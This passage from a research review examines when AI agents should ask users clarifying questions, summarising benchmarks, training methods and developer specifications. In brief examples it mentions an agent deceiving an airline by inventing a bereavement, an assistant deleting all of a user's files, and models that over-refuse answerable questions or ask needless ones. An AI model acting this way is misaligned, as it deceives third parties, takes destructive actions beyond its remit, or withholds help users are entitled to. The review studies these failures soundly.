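These six are among the 16 models tested. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter write that Claude Opus 4.5 excels at recognising harmful actions, but in the last column it leads the two GPT-5 models by only one scenario.

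The low pass rates partly reflect how the scenarios were chosen. A scenario was kept only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the best score of 48.3% doesn't mean agents miss something in half of ordinary requests. The failures are still informative. In 156 runs where an agent met some of the requirements but not all, one common problem was acting before checking for relevant information, such as a conflict in the user's calendar.

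In some of the scenarios, asking would probably be better than inferring. When a user says "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor", the agent is supposed to remove internal comments about pricing. An assistant who noticed those comments could reasonably ask whether the vendor should see them, since nobody can unsend the email and the user can answer in seconds. The benchmark gives agents no way to ask.

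### Learning what a user usually leaves out

An assistant can also avoid asking a question by remembering the answer to an earlier one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to "normalize" some data. This could mean min–max scaling, which turns 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 1. It could also mean standardising, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, giving about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the user has meant standardising in every previous session, the assistant should probably assume it again.

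The CAPA benchmark has 600 coding sessions with simulated users who each leave out information in a consistent way. The sessions come in 60 groups of ten. A model can read the first five sessions in a group, including how each misunderstanding was resolved, and has to handle the other five. It has up to eight turns to ask questions and submit code.

When the 12 models had a user's history, the share of tasks they solved within eight turns rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The share they solved in their first reply rose by 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most on this measure, from 24.3% to 60.3%.

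To test whether the models had learned about the particular user, Xu and colleagues gave three of them the same number of sessions from other users. They also tested a "gate", in which a second model reads the user's history and either points out the most useful earlier session or explains what is still unclear. The figures below are shares of tasks solved in the first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history | Same user's history with gate |
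|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

For GPT-5.5, other people's sessions produced 93% of the improvement, so it seems to have learned little about the individual user. GLM-5.2 gained another 12 points from the right user's history, which is better evidence of personal learning. The comparison may understate that learning because a stranger's history can also be relevant. Each simulated user has two of six possible habits, so two random users share at least one about 60% of the time.

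The paper's title claims fewer clarifications, but its main scores measure solved tasks and turns. A turn can contain a question or a wrong program, so we can't tell from these scores how many questions the history made unnecessary.

Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones. If the student has mentioned the ban on pandas in five earlier sessions, the model should avoid pandas in her next assignment. If she then asks for help with a summer job, the old rule may not apply, and she can correct the model's assumption if the model states it.

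### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to understand what people intend and to use judgement when they don't fully understand it.

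The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if possible, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Thezvi, Infobae and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* give more specific examples.

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a chicken pad thai, and an old email mentions a severe peanut allergy | Ask about adding a note before placing the order |
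| The user once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets, and now wants a chocolate cake | Ask once, then order if the user confirms |
| The same user wants cupcakes for their child's class | Order without asking |
| The user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group from earlier conversations | Use the restaurants' names without asking which company it is |
| The user wants help comparing job offers | Use priorities the user has mentioned before, make them visible and allow corrections |

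Most of these fit the decision rule. The allergy question takes seconds to answer and could prevent serious harm, whereas a wrong guess about the restaurant group is unlikely and easy to correct.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model to agree on limits in advance, which can replace several later questions with one at the start. In Clubic's account, a model arranging a business trip to London first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would benefit the user.

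The model should also respect some unstated limits. If a user tells it to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and it learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, it must not invent a death in the family. It should tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay the fee.

An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, the assistant was supposed to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions as appropriate. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made stating assumptions and asking questions only a guideline, the weakest kind of default.

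The October 2026 version changes controlling and communicating side effects to a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. That makes sense when the user understands the risk, but someone who tells an agent to stop checking may not know what it is about to delete.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* favors developing good judgement in Claude models over giving them strict rules, but it says rules are most useful when mistakes are serious enough to make predictability critical. Applied to missing information, this approach would let Claude decide case by case whether to ask about pandas, but have it follow a firmer rule before deleting the only copy of sales.csv.

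Anthropic also worries that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, which might teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule to always ask before starting work could carry the same risk. Anthropic says it doesn't want help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt".

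OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a model should serve the purpose behind an instruction and respect people's right to make their own decisions. Both admit that their models don't always behave as described, which is consistent with how rarely chat models ask. They differ mainly in how specific their guidance is. OpenAI's examples let a user predict that ChatGPT should ask about the peanut allergy, whereas a Claude user would have to work out the answer from Anthropic's broader principles.

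Specific examples are useful only if they cover difficult cases, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. In the allergy and cake examples, an old email or an earlier instruction gives the model a reason to ask.

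## Why do models answer first, and what changes that?

Models probably answer first because their training and tests reward an immediate, complete reply. Experiments partly support this explanation, since changing the reward or the instructions makes models ask more questions. How much each cause contributes to the behaviour of commercial chat models is still unknown.

### Raters who see only the next reply

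After its initial training on text, a chat model usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and the chat model then learns to write replies that score well.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models learn to presume what users want because raters judge each response without seeing the rest of the conversation. For example, a rater might compare a finished function with the question "Are there libraries you may not use?" The function looks like a completed job, and the rater can't see what code the question would have led to.

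They offer this as speculation, and they didn't study human raters' choices. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some support with an example in which a user requests a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked what the user wanted. A model that scored each reply for immediate helpfulness gave the code the higher score, even though it was wrong for this user. But this is a single example, and the rater was a model, not a person.

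They also trained the same small model on document writing with different rewards. Rewards based on a simulation of the rest of the conversation produced better documents and more interaction than rewards based on the immediate reply. Experiments therefore show that judging replies one at a time can make a model less interactive. The claim that human raters undervalue clarifying questions is still conjecture.

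### Benchmarks and instructions

Common tests for search agents, such as GAIA and BrowseComp, mostly assume the query is complete, as Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* describes benchmarks for research agents in the same way. On such a test, an agent gains nothing by asking. It's plausible that developers who aim for high scores end up with models that don't ask, but no experiment has traced that effect.

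There is better evidence that scoring rules can push a model toward either answering or declining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for declining a question the model could have answered. Without a penalty, the model did best at declining unanswerable questions and identifying what was missing. But it also refused many more answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

Some newer benchmarks give models credit for asking questions. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how much it improves the final search result. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also penalizes unnecessary turns. Llama 4 Scout often found the user's intent on that benchmark but scored poorly because of deductions.

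Charging for bad questions can itself encourage guessing. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) therefore makes an irrelevant question cheap at the start of a conversation and more expensive later. If *P* preferences matter to the task, the user has revealed *r* of them, and each gap has about κ possible readings, the charge is multiplied by

1 ÷ κ^(P − r).

With three preferences and κ = 2, an irrelevant question receives one eighth of the full penalty at first, half after the user has revealed two preferences, and the full penalty after the user has revealed all three.

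Agents may also ask rarely because their system prompt or harness includes an instruction to continue without the user. Telling reasoning models to ask if necessary nearly doubled how often they asked about a fact missing from a mathematics problem, so instructions do matter. The harness matters too, but the AM-Bench results can't isolate the effect of an instruction to keep working, so its role remains conjecture.

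### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the rating procedure so that the rater answers the clarifying question and reads the model's next reply before choosing, instead of comparing two first replies.

They tested this with simulated raters on factual questions that have several accepted answers. Each accepted answer stands for one user who wants that answer. The training has six steps:

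1. GPT-4 writes clarifying questions, and a small model learns from about 8,000 of them. A version that can choose whether to ask also learns from direct answers.
2. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer to each factual question.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
4. A second trained model gives each user a final answer based on that reply.
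5. Each first reply receives a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins a tie.
6. Further training makes the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each means a different version. A direct answer naming the 1982 actress is right for one of them, so it scores 1/3. Asking "Which version do you mean?" scores 1 if the model then gives each user the right name. Asking "Would you like her full name?" leads to the same guess for everyone, so it also scores 1/3 and loses the tie to the direct answer. A rater who meant the 1982 version and saw only the first replies would choose the direct answer, but the new method scores the question about the version higher.

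The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the model's answers match the set that the users wanted. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can choose, before ranking by final answers | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
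| Can choose, after ranking by final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by final answers beat ranking them with the ordinary reward model by four to six points. Both methods compared questions with other questions, so the result shows that the ordinary reward model was worse at picking a useful question, but not that it favoured direct answers.

When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask for clarification, ranking by final answers raised the share of factual questions on which it asked from 12% to 56%. But it hardly learned when to ask. The published figures imply that it asked on roughly 58% of ambiguous questions and 53% of clear ones. Asking just as often but at random would have given an F1 of 23.4 instead of 24.3.

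Always asking also raised scores on clear questions, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user had the expected answer when replying and may have given hints, even though the researchers threw out replies that contained the answer.

The scoring also penalises asking a question only in a tie. If only five of 100 students are not allowed to use pandas, the method still favours asking all 100 about libraries, even when the questions take more time than they save.

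This paper is one source of later training methods that score a reply by how the conversation turns out. One forerunner, STaR-GATE, used simulated users earlier in 2024 to select good clarifying questions for training.

### Warning an agent about ambiguity

Changing a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. Tao, Deng and colleagues tested adding a warning to the prompt on DiscoBench, a set of 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities or factual errors. Each task is a chain of steps, and at each step the agent can search, ask a simulated user, or answer.

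One task begins with a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award", which describes two of the studio's games. An agent that picks the wrong one can still find a publisher in the next step, with no sign that the search has gone wrong.

The researchers ran the agents once without any mention of ambiguity and once with a reminder to watch for it and ask if necessary. These are averages over ten models:

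| Measure | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| Steps passed | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| Detection F1 | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| Questions to the user per task | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Steps with a question where it was the right one | 90% | 89% |

"Detection" here means asking about the right problem at a step where a question is needed, so an agent that notices an ambiguity but doesn't ask about it gets no credit. The warning nearly doubled the number of questions without making them noticeably less accurate.

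Final accuracy rose much less than detection, partly because guesses often succeed. At ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed passed 56.5% of the time after three searches or fewer and 51.9% after more. If a warning turns 20 of every 100 guesses into questions, the number of steps passed therefore rises by only about

20 × (0.93 − 0.54) ≈ 8.

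The real gain could be smaller still, because agents may have asked at steps where a question was easier to use.

A correct final answer also depends on every step in the chain. The tasks have an average of 2.2 ambiguous steps, about twice the number of questions agents asked with the warning. Agents also make mistakes unrelated to ambiguity. Five of the models answered only 43 to 81% correctly even on fully specified versions of the tasks.

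Tao and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 passed more steps with the warning but gave slightly fewer correct final answers. The fall from 39.8% to 38.9% is about two tasks and could easily be chance. They also suggest that agents that search repeatedly before guessing have noticed the ambiguity but fail to ask. That may be true, but harder steps could also cause both more searching and more wrong guesses.

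Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the one model tested at two reasoning settings, did better with more reasoning. It asked correctly at 47.3% of ambiguous steps with high effort and 37.2% with medium effort. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, extra training in reasoning made two models worse at abstaining from answering, but retraining a model is different from raising its reasoning effort.

A general instruction to ask questions can waste the user's time. In a study by Wu and colleagues, people wrote documents with either an ordinary model or the same model prompted to ask questions. The reported time savings imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

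### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM trains a model to give replies that make the rest of the conversation go well. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines success at the task with a model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt to ask questions.

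| Result | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The gains are consistent but small in absolute terms. Most of the code still failed.

Training also increased needless questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 9.6%. They describe its accuracy on clear questions as high, but it asked needless questions nearly three times as often as the original model. The new task was very different from coding, so the model may judge better when to ask on the kind of work it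 was trained on.

In the document study of 201 people, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. This evidence is valuable because real people answered the questions. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how a user who wants one quick answer would react.

### Rewarding the question itself

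Other methods reward particular qualities in a question. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to four: the bug report doesn't already answer the question, the question is specific to the bug, a user could answer it, and the missing information affects success. Rewarding the first discourages needless questions. Similarly, HiL-Bench's training subtracted points for irrelevant questions.

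*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes rewarding a question for how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. *When and What to Ask* (2026) bases the reward on a checklist of what the model should clarify. It reports better accuracy and more efficient conversations, including on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that the model didn't just ask more questions about everything.

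Training a model to prefer good replies over bad ones can also make it less likely to act on details it doesn't have. *When2Call* (2025) tests whether a model should use a tool, ask for a missing detail, or say that it can't help. An 8-billion-parameter model made up tool calls in 7.0% of the relevant cases when it was trained only on good examples, and in 1.2% when it was trained to prefer good replies over bad ones.

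### Choosing questions from a tool's arguments

An agent uses a tool by filling in arguments, such as the number to call or the date of a flight. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE-Agent, a system that uses those arguments to decide what to ask. The system lists the tool calls the user might want and gives each one a certainty.

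A stated argument has a certainty of 1. An unstated argument with *n* possible values has a certainty of 1/*n*, and one with unlimited possible values has a certainty close to 0. The certainty of a call is the product of these numbers. The value of a question is then

value = [sum of the highest certainty in each group of calls that the answers would separate] − [highest certainty now].

Suppose a user says "Text Maya", and Maya has a home number and a work number. Each call has a certainty of 0.5. Asking which number to use would separate them, so the value is

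(0.5 + 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5.

If the user says "Call Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, only one call is possible and its certainty is 1. The value of asking a question is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent makes the call.

SAGE-Agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same argument. It asks only if the remaining value is at least a tenth of the highest certainty. A second question about Maya's number would be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent wouldn't ask again.

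The formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Choosing between two phone numbers counts the same as choosing between two files to delete. The formula also treats all possible values as equally likely, even if Maya nearly always uses her home number.

Suri and colleagues tested the system on ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files. Some requests are complete, some leave out or obscure up to three arguments, and some are impossible to carry out as written. A simulated user answers questions and makes follow-up requests. The table shows results with GPT-4o. Coverage is the share of required tool calls that the agent made with the correct arguments.

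| Method | Coverage, ambiguous | Questions per task, ambiguous | Coverage, complete | Questions per task, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| ProCoT, which reasons about ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, which compares sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Agent prompted with the tools' argument rules | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
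| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent did best while asking the fewest questions. The paper's reported gain of "7–39%" on ambiguous tasks is relative; in absolute terms it is 4 to 17 percentage points. With the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, SAGE-Agent led the best alternative by only 2 points.

It halved the number of questions on complete requests but still asked about one per task. Suri and colleagues say this approaches the ideal of zero. That is a generous reading, although each task also includes about two follow-up requests.

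They also used the certainties to train small models on the choices in *When2Call*. A correct tool call received a larger reward when certainty was high, and a correct question received a larger reward when certainty was low. Accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 36.5% to 55.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and to 65.2% when the certainties were used. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the certainties added about 18 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and accuracy improved much less when the test gave the models a list of options. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether needless questions became more common.

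Another approach divides the work among several agents. The coding system in *Ask or Assume?* (2026) did better than a single agent, which scored 61.20%, and asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

### Do these methods help with unstated constraints?

None of these experiments tested a user's unstated ban on a tool, library or file. Zhang, Knox and Choi used ambiguous factual questions. DiscoBench covers unclear names, versions and ranking criteria, as well as factual errors. ClarifyBench leaves out arguments that its tools need, and its impossible requests conflict with the tools' rules rather than the user's unstated rules.

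CollabLLM comes closer because the simulated user in its coding tasks has a full description and may leave requirements out of the first message, such as whether to remove common words. But Wu and colleagues report only overall results, so the effect on unstated constraints is unclear.

Two other benchmarks remove requirements more deliberately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) deletes details such as "black" or "leather" from half of its shopping requests and leaves the rest complete, so it can also count needless questions. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) gives an agent a business problem but withholds conditions that would change its mathematical formulation, as a limit on overtime would in a staffing plan. The missing requirements in both benchmarks determine whether a result is acceptable, not which actions the agent may take.

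SAGE-Agent's method probably wouldn't discover that the student isn't allowed to use pandas. If her request supplies every argument the tool needs, the certainty is 1 and no question has any value. The method could measure uncertainty about forbidden libraries only if the tool had an argument for them.

Training on future turns could teach a model to ask about libraries, but only if some of the simulated students are banned from using certain ones. If too many are, the model may also learn to ask a shop owner who doesn't care which library it uses.
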